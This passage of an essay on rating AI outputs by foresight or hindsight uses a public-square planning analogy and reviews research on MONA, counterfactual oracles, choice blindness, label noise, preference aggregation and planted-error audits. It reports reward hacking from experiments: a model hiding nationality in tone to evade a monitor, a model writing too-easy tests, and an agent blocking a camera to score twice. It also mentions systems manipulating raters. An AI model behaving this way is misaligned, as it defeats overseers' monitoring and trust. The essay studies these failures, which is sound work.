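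*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a stricter version, the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, the developers hide the system's answer from everyone and have an automatic process check it. The system earns a reward only on those occasions:

R′ = I × R

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. Persuading people earns nothing, because nobody reads the answers that count. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that this also removes the incentive for self-fulfilling answers, such as a prediction of crowds that draws a crowd.

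A counterfactual oracle could learn to forecast how many people will cross the old square next June, because the city can count the people while keeping the forecast hidden. It can't learn the effects of a new design this way, because the city won't build a design that stays hidden, so there will be no result to check.

Even a perfectly neutral adviser needs customers. Drexler warns that if developers compete on how much people want their systems' advice, the most appealing systems will win, and their advice will often be harmful. This can happen without any developer training a system to manipulate people, because clients select for appeal whenever they choose the adviser that makes them feel most confident.

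### The case for approving in advance

Rewarding a system for good results also rewards the methods it used, including any that nobody noticed or understood. Hindsight therefore carries a risk, though it has looked safer than foresight so far. To address this risk, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") for having people approve each step before its consequences are known.

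In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose the action with the highest total of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with a person's judgement:

reward now + approval now

The evaluator bases her approval of a step on how much she expects it to help later. The system can still carry out long plans, but only because she thinks each step is promising. It gets no credit when a step helps in a way she didn't foresee, so training doesn't teach it to set up such benefits.

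In one of Farquhar's experiments, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers generated synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

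With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's as worrying, then based its decisions on that difference. The monitor did not flag this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

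The same thing happened in two other settings. Under ordinary training, a model that wrote tests for its own code learned to make them too easy, and a simulated agent learned to block a camera so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both. In the coding task, the model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs, according to separate, thorough tests.

Farquhar and colleagues then based approval on outcomes. They had a fixed copy of the model decide on each rewritten application and used its decision as the approval score, and the hidden signals came back. They present this as a warning about simulated hindsight and say that foresight ratings will be safer for systems far more capable than people.

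The two teams' results are compatible. In the shop, the customer's forecast was easy to manipulate, but whether the television had 8K was a plain fact. In the loan experiment, rewarding the outcome encouraged something the designers didn't want. The better basis for judgement is whichever developers can trust more, the rater's forecast (foresight) or their own measure of the outcome (hindsight). Foresight is better for judging the plan to close the park next door, because the plan would raise visitor numbers but no planner would approve it.

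MONA does not stop the chatbot from lying about the television, because the lie takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say a system still has an incentive to make the rater think its next action will turn out well. They recommend making steps no larger than people can judge accurately and using other methods to catch deception within a step.

Like Christiano's approval-directed agent, MONA loses any benefit that the rater can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts took the move for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

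If expert forecasts are as weak as those of Wen's specialists, experts who must approve plans in advance will also pass over many good ideas that aren't especially strange. Requiring their approval would still keep a system from pursuing plans that no expert could follow, but it wouldn't help much in choosing the best of the other plans.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced perfect approval in the camera task with a model trained to predict it. In the original project's published data, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA with perfect approval. With the trained approval model, Heath's best agent never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. That agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have needed more training.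 Because the agent did so little, the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the safeguard works.

### Prototypes, simulations and pilots

Farquhar objects to rewarding a system for outcomes. A city can build a prototype to inform its own decision without training the system on the result, which avoids the incentive that such rewards create. The city can also choose how much evidence to allow into the sandbox and how much risk to accept outside it.

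For some research ideas, a trial can provide nearly all the evidence. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a program that takes written ideas for training language models, turns each into code, runs the experiment and returns a benchmark score. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a similar system that runs each idea in a sandboxed copy of the code. The scoring code is in a separate file that the program can't reach, so an idea can't succeed by changing its own score. The sandbox provides real outcomes because the whole experiment takes place inside a computer. A public square is built and used in the physical world, so each kind of trial tests only part of its design.

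| Trial | What it tests | What people still have to guess | Cost if the design is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind simulation | Comfort under the canopy | Whether anyone will come | None |
| Full-size model of the ramp and benches | Whether people can use them | How they will fit into the square | A few days' carpentry |
| Weekend with movable seats and a hired tent | Who comes and where they sit | Winter, and what happens when the novelty fades | Two days of disruption |
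| One corner built first | Noise, cleaning and daily use | How the finished square will work | A corner to rebuild |

An imperfect trial can still change a forecast a great deal. Suppose residents have seen sunny drawings and think there is a 10% chance that the canopy will make the square windswept. As in the earlier example, 90% would approve of a sheltered square and 10% of a windswept one, so they expect approval of 82%. The city now runs a wind simulation that gives the right answer 90% of the time, and it predicts a windswept square. The odds move from 1 to 9 to

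(1 × 0.9) : (9 × 0.1) = 1 : 1

so the chance of a windswept square is now 50%, and expected approval falls to 50%. If a second test of the same accuracy agrees, the chance rises to 90% and expected approval falls to 18%. This assumes that the tests make independent mistakes. Two simulations that both leave out the tall building across the road should count as little more than one.

A trial is most useful to the city when its result could change the decision. If everyone already likes the benches, even a realistic model bench will add little. It also makes sense to run the cheap trials first and to decide beforehand which results would stop the project, because people who have spent a year on a design tend to find reasons to continue.

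Small pilots, like small samples of commissions, can miss rare problems. If the canopy is dangerous on one day in a thousand, a 30-day trial has a 97% chance of missing it, and a trial long enough to catch the danger would expose people to it. To find that kind of fault before anyone stands under the canopy, the city still has to rely on an engineer's calculations.

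## Do stated preferences show what people want from a design?

Residents may misjudge what an unbuilt square will be like. But even a resident who pictures it accurately may give an answer that doesn't show what she wants, because "what she wants" can mean at least four things.

Suppose the city will build either a garden or a market square. A resident tells the panel she prefers the garden. Yet when a nearby town opened one of each, she went to the market most Saturdays and hardly ever to the garden. She has high blood pressure, and an hour's walk in the garden would do her more good than an hour at the market. But she works until seven, and if she knew the city planned to lock the garden at dusk, she would ask for the market instead.

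| | This resident | How the city could find out | What can distort the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she says she prefers | Garden | Ask her | The wording, the alternatives on show, the absence of a price |
| What she chooses | Market | Count her visits | Habit, bus routes, opening hours |
| What serves her | Garden | Measure her health, or whether she achieves her aims | Somebody has to decide what counts as a benefit |
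| What she would prefer if informed | Market | Tell her the facts and ask again | Nobody can supply every relevant fact |

Economists call a preference they infer from choices a revealed preference. It isn't necessarily a better guide than what people say, since this resident may go to the market only because her bus stops there. A panel's ratings record her stated preference, and the city needs a further argument to infer any of the other three from it.

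### Do people know what they chose?

Many psychologists think that people often form a preference when somebody asks about it, rather than reporting one they already have. They base it on whatever the question brings to mind.

People often fail to notice when somebody switches the thing they chose, an effect called choice blindness. In the original study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of female faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds they used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. The swap can also change what people like. *Manipulation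 Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which people's liking for the swapped-in option rose within seconds.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on RLHF ratings. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, raters saw a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. For four pairs per person, the answer shown was the one the rater had rejected. Raters reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

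People sometimes notice a swap without reporting it. In 34.5% of the 200 cases, the justification fitted the answer that the rater had chosen, which suggests some memory of it. In 21% it fitted the swapped answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to fit either ("Good response. I like it"). Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that people covertly detect some swaps they don't report. So the figure of 91% includes people who didn't care or who trusted the page over their own memory, as well as people who were fooled.

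The 91% isn't an error rate for RLHF labels either, because a rating platform records the click and nobody swaps the answers afterwards. Evaluators have to repeat the question to find out whether the clicks are stable, as Zhao did with the art specialists. Wu's result is better evidence about the explanations people give. If a planner writes to residents, "You told us you wanted a market," and few object, she shouldn't take this as confirmation that they did.

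### How much label noise does a reward model tolerate?

In another experiment, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's public collection of 160,800 chatbot comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. The margin by which a small model (86 million parameters) scored the preferred answer above the other one fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model (2 billion parameters), the margin fell by half at 32.6%.

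Halving the margin sounds worse than it is. If a share s of labels is reversed at random, a pair that people split p to 1 − p appears in the data as

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If p is 90% and s is 16.3%, p′ is 77%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between the two answers shrinks from 2.20 to 1.21, close to the halving Wu measured. But p′ stays above half whenever p does, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. So random errors make a well-fitted model less confident without changing which answer it scores higher, and more data can compensate for them.

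Errors do more harm when they cluster in close pairs. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. People's answers are also most likely to depend on the wording or the order when pairs are close.

Accuracy on test pairs, the usual quality check, would miss much of this. The small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were reversed, and by 4.5 points when 30% were. With half reversed, the labels were no better than coin tosses, and using the model to pick the best of 64 answers brought no real improvement. Yet the model's scores for the winning answer kept rising as it chose from more answers, just as the winning design's rating rises when a city considers more designs.

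Replacing the raters with chatbots doesn't remove the problem. Wu calmly told 15 chatbots that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some of the good results depended on the chatbot rereading its own reasons. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 choose without giving reasons, it accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the chatbots to reconsider, the median chatbot changed its choice 91.4% of the time.

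### One design at a time, or two together?

Comparing designs makes raters agree more than scoring them does, as the study of Chinese paintings found. It can also change which design wins.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more. This second difference was not significant by itself (p = 0.1), though the reversal between the two conditions was.

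A second experiment had the opposite weakness, so the two support each other. Students set a salary for a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the results:

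| | Experienced candidate | Candidate with high grades |
|---|---|---|
| Students saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students saw one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Here the gap was clear when students saw one candidate and not quite significant when they saw both.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Students at that university knew that 4.9 was an excellent average, but few could say whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw it next to 10. When they judged one candidate alone, they relied on the grades because those were easy to judge, even if experience mattered more to them.

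The same thing could happen with two public squares, one with 40 trees and new paving, the other with 60 trees and worn paving. Residents who see only one drawing will notice the state of the paving but won't know whether 40 trees is many. If they see both drawings side by side, 60 trees will obviously seem better than 40.

People sometimes judge options better when they compare them than when they see only one. In another of Hsee's experiments, people who each saw only one of two dinnerware sets valued 24 intact pieces more than the same 24 with seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. Hsee (1998) reports that the order reversed when people saw both sets. Having seven extra intact pieces leaves nobody worse off, so the separate judgements were mistaken.

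But a visitor to the finished square will see only one design. If 20 more trees make the square cooler in August, she benefits even if she could not have said that 40 was too few, and it was right to count them when comparing the designs. If she would never feel the difference, the comparison gave weight to a number that doesn't matter to her. Comparison can also change people's preferences about money. Hsee and colleagues describe a study of a dispute between neighbours in which 75% of people who saw both settlements preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each, while 71% of people rated the equal split higher when they judged the settlements one at a time. Neither answer is obviously wrong, and Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments leave open whether either way of asking is reliable.

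### Answers that cost nothing

Residents who approve of a canopy in a sandbox don't have to pay for it. Economists have studied how this affects people's answers because governments use surveys to value things like clean rivers, which have no market price. They call the effect hypothetical bias, which usually means the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the offer is real. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects several competing definitions.

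In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues combined 83 comparisons from 28 studies that had used the same method to measure stated and real values. Stated values were on average 2.6 times the real ones, but a few extreme results, including a ratio of 25, pulled that average up. The median ratio was 1.35, so in a typical comparison people who said they would pay $13.50 paid $10. That gap is much smaller than the factor of two or three that economists often quote.

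Murphy and colleagues found that overstatement grows with the amount, so correcting for it can change how the designs compare. Suppose households say they would pay $30 a year for a canopy and $20 for more trees, but would really pay half of the first sum and three-quarters of the second. Both are then worth $15 a year to them, and the canopy led only because they did not have to pay. If people instead overstated everything by 35%, the city could divide each amount by 1.35 and the order of the designs would not change.

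Researchers disagree about whether asking people to choose between options reduces bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose than when they named a price. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, found the same for choice experiments in a larger analysis of 131 studies. But Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found that indirect methods, which work out a price from people's choices or rankings, overstated willingness to pay by more than direct questions did. The kind of product may matter, so findings about consumer goods may not apply to something like a public square.

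Penn and Hu also found that researchers can reduce the bias by warning people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate, telling them that their answers may affect what happens, or asking afterwards how sure they are. A city could easily do all three, and it could truthfully tell residents that their answers may affect what gets built.

### When the preferred plan doesn't help

A resident could pay for a design, use it, and still be worse off than with the one she rejected. Showing this requires a task where how well each option serves people can be measured. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used multi-step mathematics and trivia questions.

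For each of 300 questions, language models wrote two plans that guided the reader towards the answer without revealing it. The 126 participants chose the plan they thought would help them more, then had three minutes to answer the question using one of the two plans, picked at random. Balepur and colleagues counted a plan as more helpful if it led people to the right answer more often and faster, after allowing for differences in skill.

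The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. Across all 300 pairs, the rate was about 54%, which could easily have arisen by chance. Six reward models did little better, picking the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time.

Only about seven people tried each plan, so Balepur and colleagues must sometimes have mislabelled which was more helpful, and such errors pull the figures towards 50%. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, the 55.7% would mean a true rate of about 61%. Another of their tests avoids this problem. Participants got a plan at random, so some worked with the plan they had chosen and others with the one they had rejected. The two groups were about equally fast and accurate, so people weren't choosing plans that suited them personally but not the average user.

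People preferred short plans, and for trivia they also preferred plans that repeated the words of the question. Simple features like these accounted for 12% to 14% of the variation in preferences, but almost none of the variation in helpfulness on mathematics and about 5% on trivia. Other faults appeared only when people used the plans. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton, people preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" over one that mentioned his "major films". Several typed the first phrase into the search box and ended up on the page of an irrelevant film. Everyone who used the "major films" plan got the answer right, compared with two-thirds of those who used the preferred plan.

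These plans were instructions for reaching a fixed answer, so it was clear what counted as helping, whereas a public square has no final answer to check. The result is most relevant to the parts of a design that people use to get something done, such as signs, crossings, and the route from the bus stop to the clinic. For those, the city should time people on a mock-up instead of asking which drawing looks easier to follow.

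### Majorities that go round in circles

So far the trouble has been with individual answers. Even if every resident's preferences are clear, stable and well informed, the residents as a group may have none. Suppose the city adds a playground to the options and asks three residents to rank all three designs:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | Garden | Market | Playground |
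| Resident 2 | Market | Playground | Garden |
| Resident 3 | Playground | Garden | Market |

Among the three residents, the garden beats the market, the market beats the playground, and the playground beats the garden, each by two votes to one. Whichever one the city builds, two of the residents would agree on another option they would prefer.

If the city votes between two designs and then puts the winner against the third, the design left out of the first vote always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the outcome, even though every vote is fair.

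A reward model hides the circle, because each design wins half of its comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three the same score. The city may then conclude that residents don't mind which one it builds. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that RLHF in effect combines people's votes by the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. The Borda count also gives a three-way tie here.

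If three people ranked three designs at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) would form a circle. Circles are usually rarer among real residents because they share many tastes, but they can be more common when a town has three factions with different priorities.

One person's preferences can also form a circle, though the art specialists' rarely did. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) discusses this as a problem for systems that learn from observed preferences. Someone with such preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. An AI system that copied her preferences faithfully would copy the circle too. Better questions might help her, but they would not remove the circle among the three residents, because none of them is confused.

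### Wanting what is available

People form adaptive preferences by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster explained the idea with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum took it up because it undermines surveys of people who live in poverty or under oppression. Someone who has never had or expected something may sincerely say that she doesn't miss it.

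This can happen in a city without any oppression. Suppose the old square has steps on every side. A man who uses a wheelchair has gone elsewhere for 20 years and now thinks of the square as a noisy place he wouldn't enjoy anyway. When the panel asks him to rank ten improvements, he puts the ramp eighth. Women who avoid the square after dark may also rank lighting low, because they have arranged their evenings around not going there. If the city follows these rankings, it will keep the steps and poor lighting that led to them.

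Not every modest preference is adaptive. The man may have visited many accessible squares and found all of them dull. Whether his preference is adaptive depends on how he formed it, which his ranking doesn't show. A temporary ramp and a few free Saturdays would be a fair test, since he could then reject the square from experience.

Experience doesn't settle every case, though, because people also adapt to whatever the city builds. Residents who hated the canopy in the drawings may be fond of it five years later, either because they have learned that it is good or because they have got used to it. We can't tell which from the hindsight ratings that were useful for televisions.

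Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a limit to relying on informed preferences. If someone's preferences change because she has learned a fact, an AI system has more reason to serve the later ones. But if they drift, or change because she has taken up a new way of life or adapted to her surroundings, neither set is better informed, so we can't choose which set the system should serve by asking which is better informed.

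Besides designing what residents like, a system trained on approval could also get higher ratings by changing what they like. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes their wants to suit itself. Both would satisfy the preferences people expressed and earn high approval.

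### Should preferences be the standard at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use many of these problems to argue against what they call the preferentist approach, the view that AI systems should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. They describe their paper as a broad review rather than a decisive proof, and some steps in the argument are stronger than others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first claim that preferences come from values and reasons but don't contain them. A resident's choice of a garden over a market doesn't show whether she wants quiet, shade or fewer strangers. If she wants quiet, she would also choose a paved courtyard over a garden beside a motorway, but nobody could infer that from her one answer. A developer might reply that an approval model trained on thousands of ratings will learn that quiet matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that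 values are often too complicated to treat as features of the output. Judging whether an idea is novel, for example, requires knowing what everyone else has done. But they think language models already represent many such concepts roughly, so this objection may weaken as models improve.

They then argue that some values have no common scale. A resident may be unable to choose between the garden and the market because one offers peace and the other company. If the two were exactly equal for her, one extra tree in the garden should tip the balance:

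U(garden) = U(market), so U(garden + tree) > U(market)

If she still can't choose, no set of numbers describes her preferences. The neutral answers in the Montréal image tests could have meant either "equally good" or "I can't compare these", and splitting them evenly between the two systems treats them all as "equally good". This objection is sound, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are used to making trade-offs.

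A theory of how to satisfy preferences doesn't determine which ones should be satisfied. If most residents want benches that nobody can sleep on, an approval model will learn to design them. More ratings from people with homes won't settle whether the city should build them, because that is a question about how to treat homeless people.

For groups, the strongest argument on the other side is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every resident's preferences, and the AI system's, fit the standard axioms of expected utility, and that they all hold the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever every resident does. Then the system must be maximising a weighted sum:

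U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't specify the weights. If early opening leaves the woman above the market stalls 10 units worse off and 20 shoppers one unit better off each, the gain exceeds the loss by 20 to 10 under equal weights. But nothing in the ratings shows that her unit is the same size as theirs, and the art specialists couldn't agree on what a 3 meant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the premise about individuals fails if people's preferences have gaps.

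Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards that fit the systems' role and are negotiated by the people affected. For the square, residents, stallholders and neighbours might agree that it must be step-free, safe at night and quiet before eight. Ratings would then be evidence of whether a design meets those standards. They point out that much RLHF already works this way, whatever its developers call it, because raters usually have to say which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which they like.

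### What defenders of preferences can say

People have authority over their own tastes. If a resident likes red canopies, it makes no sense to tell her that a better account of her values would favour beige. Where approval is itself the standard, the argument against preferences has much less force. It still has some, because the city has to choose between what she likes on its own and what she likes next to something else, but no expert has more authority than she does to make that choice.

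A more serious worry is that if stated preferences aren't the standard, somebody else gets to say what people really want. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) is open to this objection because it argues that human preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, even when they are coherent and locally legitimate, and that developers therefore shouldn't align AI with their aggregate. A planner who believed this could overrule any consultation she disliked. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own results, warning that a system optimised purely for helpfulness could become paternalistic and impose what is good for people even when they don't want it.

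Zhi-Xuan and colleagues try to avoid paternalism through negotiation. Their ideal assistant respects a person's autonomy, and when her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them without claiming to know which is best. This works less well for groups, which may have to vote on standards, and votes among three factions can cycle over standards as easily as over designs. Where there is no real agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms that people would hypothetically agree to, but then somebody has to guess what those are. They expect people to agree more easily on a few principles than on a ranking of every possible outcome, which is plausible for a principle like "step-free" but less so for "quiet before eight".

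Defenders can also say that most of the experiments show problems with the questions rather than the preferences. Wu recommends asking raters how confident they are, checking their choices for consistency, and having them state their criteria before they choose, but didn't test whether any of this works. Discussion helped the Montréal residents notice things they had missed, but it can also lead people to defer to whoever speaks first. Agreement can increase in either case, so the increase alone doesn't show which happened. Better questions should help most where a preference depends on missing facts or a confusing format. They can't remove a voting circle, and they will do little for the man at the foot of the steps until he has tried a ramp.

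The city can at least test how much the result depends on how it asks. It can show half the residents one drawing each and the other half both drawings, and within each half tell some people about the locked gate and the cost per household. If the garden wins in all four groups, the wording and format of the question probably didn't decide the result. If it wins only among people who see both drawings and aren't told about the gate or the cost, the city must decide which of the four questions is closest to the choice it is making for residents.

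## How can ratings be checked without an answer key?

Changing the wording of a question shows how stable residents' answers are, but not whether they would notice a bad design. A city with no answer key can make one for a few drawings by deliberately adding flaws to them.

### Planted errors

An engineer takes some sound designs, thins a beam in one, puts a bench across the wheelchair route in another, and mixes them in with the real designs. The city counts how many of these errors the raters catch and how often they object to unaltered sound designs.

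In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's scores. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, then saw the AI judge's scores and marked how far they agreed with each one. In 26 cases, the researchers had replaced the AI's score with one at least two points away. The experts caught 44% of these errors and also objected to 10% of the scores that were about right.

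Counting how many known errors reviewers catch can reveal problems that their approval ratings don't show. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to fix two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to the PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

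The city can also use the two rates to correct its approval figures. Suppose its raters do as well as Dong's experts and approve 75% of the real designs. If a share θ of those designs is sound, the approvals consist of 90% of the sound designs and 56% of the unsound ones:

0.75 = 0.90θ + 0.56(1 − θ)

θ = (0.75 − 0.56) / (0.90 − 0.56) = 0.56

So only about 56% of the designs are sound. In general, let p be the approval rate, q₁ the share of sound outputs that raters approve (sensitivity), and q₀ the share of unsound outputs that they reject (specificity). Then

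θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for correcting AI judges' ratings, and the algebra is the same for human judges. At the rates above, raw approval overstates quality when fewer than about 85% of the designs are sound.

The correction makes the result less precise. Dividing by 0.34 roughly triples any error in the approval rate, so a margin of 2.7 points from 1,000 ratings becomes 8 points. The two rates are also uncertain. Dong's catch rate comes from 26 planted errors, and if the 12 experts' verdicts on each error count as one observation, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval from about 28% to 83%.

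### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

The formula assumes that raters catch natural errors as often as planted ones. Dong and colleagues found that larger errors were easier to catch, and the estimate depends heavily on which catch rate the city uses:

| Planted errors | Share caught | Estimated share of sound designs if raters approve 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Four points off | 55% | 67% |
| Three points off | 41% | 52% |
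| Two points off | 29% | 21% |

At a catch rate of 25%, the estimate falls to zero, because raters who miss 75% of errors would approve 75% of the designs even if every one were unsound. Catch rates can also depend on how subtle the errors are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost all the AI reviewers caught more of the blatant errors in scientific papers than of the subtle ones. A city should therefore plant errors of several sizes and report a catch rate for each size.

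Some evidence suggests that planted errors can stand in for natural ones. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 56% of the natural errors in a set of spreadsheets, similar to the rates in studies with planted errors. But people had made those errors, and an AI system trained on human approval may make different ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback leaves the kinds of errors that people miss. If so, planting obvious errors tests for mistakes that training has already made rare, and overestimates the share of the system's errors that people catch.

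Some errors are also hard to plant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to remove every trace of a fact from medical notes. Of 126 attempts, 44% failed, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. A test built only from the successes would leave out the more typical case, in which part of the information survives. Dong and colleagues dropped eight of their 34 planted errors because an expert could not verify them from the video alone. That makes the test fairer to the experts, but some natural errors can't be verified that way either.

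The catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. The catch rate would probably have been lower if the set had contained more omissions, and Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the set compares with the errors in real papers.

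Planting many errors may also make raters more careful than usual. An AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) checked more when its instructions stated a higher error rate. People might do the same if they learn that one drawing in five is faulty. Dong's experts knew the AI could be wrong but didn't know that anyone had tampered with its scores.

Comparing two systems is riskier still, because raters may find one system's errors easier to spot. Suppose the city measures its raters' catch rate on system A's designs and uses it for system B as well:

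| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Designs that are sound | 60% | 55% |
| Unsound designs that raters catch | 44% | 30% |
| Designs that raters approve | 76% | 81% |
| Corrected estimate using A's catch rate | 60% | 74% |

B's designs are worse, but raters approve more of them because their errors are subtler. The correction then widens B's misleading lead from 5 points to 14. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case with AI judges. Two language models answered biology questions, and a correction that applied the same error rates to both confidently favoured the less accurate one.

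Researchers sometimes have to borrow error rates anyway. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects an automatic count of how often two reviewers make the same point. The error rates come from pairs that include an AI reviewer, and the researchers call applying them to pairs of human reviewers "plausible but untested". Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity plus specificity minus one for each system separately, and distrusting the correction if this number is small, as it is for Dong's experts (0.34), or if it differs between systems.

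### Questions that the experimenter can answer

The city can test raters on cases where it already knows the outcome, instead of spoiling designs. It could show residents the original drawings for pairs of squares that opened in other towns ten years ago, ask which square in each pair attracted more visitors, and check their answers against the visitor counts. If residents are right 70% of the time, the city would need about 66 pairs to distinguish this reliably from guessing.

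AI researchers use a similar design to test methods for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the AI system's ability lies between those of ordinary participants and experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the system without expert help. The experts mark the results only at the end, to measure how well the whole procedure works.

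In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version that used questions with known answers in place of the experts. Participants answered difficult exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had only five minutes to read. They could question an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored up to 36 points higher than they did alone. They also scored about 10 points higher than the assistant did by itself, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers.

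The experiment was small, with 100 questions and five people per task. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each task who did better unaided than the AI, because the design requires participants who know less than the system. The results therefore show only that a few people can supervise a system that beats them at a task.

Two later studies with the same basic design, both described above, were less encouraging. Wen and Zhong's readers misjudged more answers after the model was trained to win approval, and the specialists who compared research ideas did no better than guessing. Bowman's participants may have done better partly because their assistant had not been trained to mislead the people checking it on these tasks.

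Old squares have a similar limitation, because human architects drew them and their drawings don't contain whatever flattering tricks an AI system might have learned. The test also includes only designs that were built, so it can't show whether residents would have spotted the disasters that earlier planners rejected. A good result would show that residents can judge ordinary drawings, which is necessary but not sufficient for judging the AI's.

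### Answers that must fit together

Even when nobody knows the right answer to a question, people can find errors by checking whether a system's answers to related questions are consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) did this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and found that a chess engine stronger than any human sometimes gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions. They also found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sports record would get worse over time, which is impossible.

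Inconsistent answers put a lower limit on the error. Suppose a system estimates a 10% chance that the canopy will make the square windswept and, in a separate conversation, a 70% chance that it won't. These should add up to 100%. If the true chance of a windswept square is t, the two errors add up to

|0.10 − t| + |0.70 − (1 − t)| ≥ 0.20

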